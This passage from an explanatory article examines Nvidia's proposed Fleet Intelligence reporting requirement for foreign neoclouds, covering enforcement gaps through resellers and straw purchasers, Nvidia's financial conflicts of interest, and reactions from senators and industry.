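To enforce the software requirement, Nvidia would also have to compare the number of GPUs each neocloud has received with the number reporting to Fleet Intelligence. Suppose a neocloud has received 1,000 GPUs and 960 are reporting. If the company explains that 25 are waiting for installation and 10 are under repair, Nvidia would still need to ask about the other five. Without this comparison, a neocloud could enroll most of its GPUs, describe itself as compliant and do what it liked with the rest. Nvidia has the shipping records it needs, at least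 where it knows which neocloud received each server.

A mandate also gives diverters that want more chips a new reason to enroll through a proxy in an approved country, so Nvidia could end up with fewer unenrolled companies but more false records.

### Resellers and earlier buyers

Huang's description of the supply chain also suggests that a neocloud may have no contract with Nvidia if it buys its servers from a computer maker or reseller. To bind that neocloud, Nvidia would have to make the computer maker include the requirement in its sales contracts, and the computer maker would have to do the same with its distributors. Any seller in the chain could weaken the requirement by leaving it out of its contracts or failing to enforce it.

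A buyer might also avoid the requirement by claiming not to be a neocloud. For example, a straw purchaser like those alleged in the Houston investigation could tell a reseller that 500 GPUs were for an engineering firm's own use. The seller would have to check the buyer's business to know whether the software requirement applied.

Nvidia has some influence over earlier buyers that want its next generation of chips, but much less over companies that have finished expanding, gone out of business or sold their GPUs. It could withhold technical support or software updates, but it has not announced any such penalty.

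### A supplier policing its own customers

Nvidia depends too heavily on neoclouds to judge them impartially. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) calculates that neoclouds and leading AI developers together accounted for $47.5 billion, or 44%, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in third-quarter data-center revenue. That total includes American companies, so the requirement affects a smaller share. Tunguz also points out that the largest cloud providers, unlike neoclouds, are designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

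Nvidia also has money at stake in these companies beyond chip sales. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia's role to that of a central bank, because it backs both its customers and demand for their services. If Nvidia cut off a neocloud it had helped finance, it might lose much more than the next order. An Nvidia employee reviewing a doubtful location record would therefore have a commercial reason to accept a badly configured proxy as the explanation.

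Nvidia also has incentives to act on a mismatch. Demand for its GPUs still exceeds supply, so it can usually sell a refused customer's allocation to someone else. The records would also make it harder for Nvidia to argue that it did not know where its chips had gone, which gives it a strong reason to investigate if someone outside the company can eventually see the mismatch. An auditor with access to the complete records, rather than a report filtered by the customer, would provide much of the pressure to investigate.

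### Reactions

No foreign neocloud seems to have commented publicly on the requirement. Richard Rudometkin, the executive at International Computer Concepts who was willing to adopt the tool to get his customers approved, was more worried about the government's new licensing rules. He told Martin that they were "another hurdle" whose effect on business was not yet clear, and feared that they could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he supported additional safeguards to weed out bad actors. Because he works for a seller, he may be more patient with the software than the companies that have to run it.

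Senators wanted more than voluntary action by Nvidia. In his opening statement, according to Hendrix's transcript, Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be entrusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He later told Huang that he hoped for vigorous support for Republican colleagues' export-control bills, which he wanted included in the annual defense bill. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of successfully lobbying to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defense bill. If she is right, senators have good reason to be wary of Nvidia offering its own restrictions while they negotiate this year's bill.

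Trump was more sympathetic. During the hearing, he wrote that the investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be allowed to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

Patience saw the requirement as a sign of how quickly political pressure reaches the industry, and argued that companies should help lawmakers understand how computing power is "built, sold and resold". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the same committee on December 17. Senators could ask him whether BIS will accept Fleet Intelligence records in its audits. Nvidia has offered the records for that purpose, but BIS has not publicly said what it would do with them.
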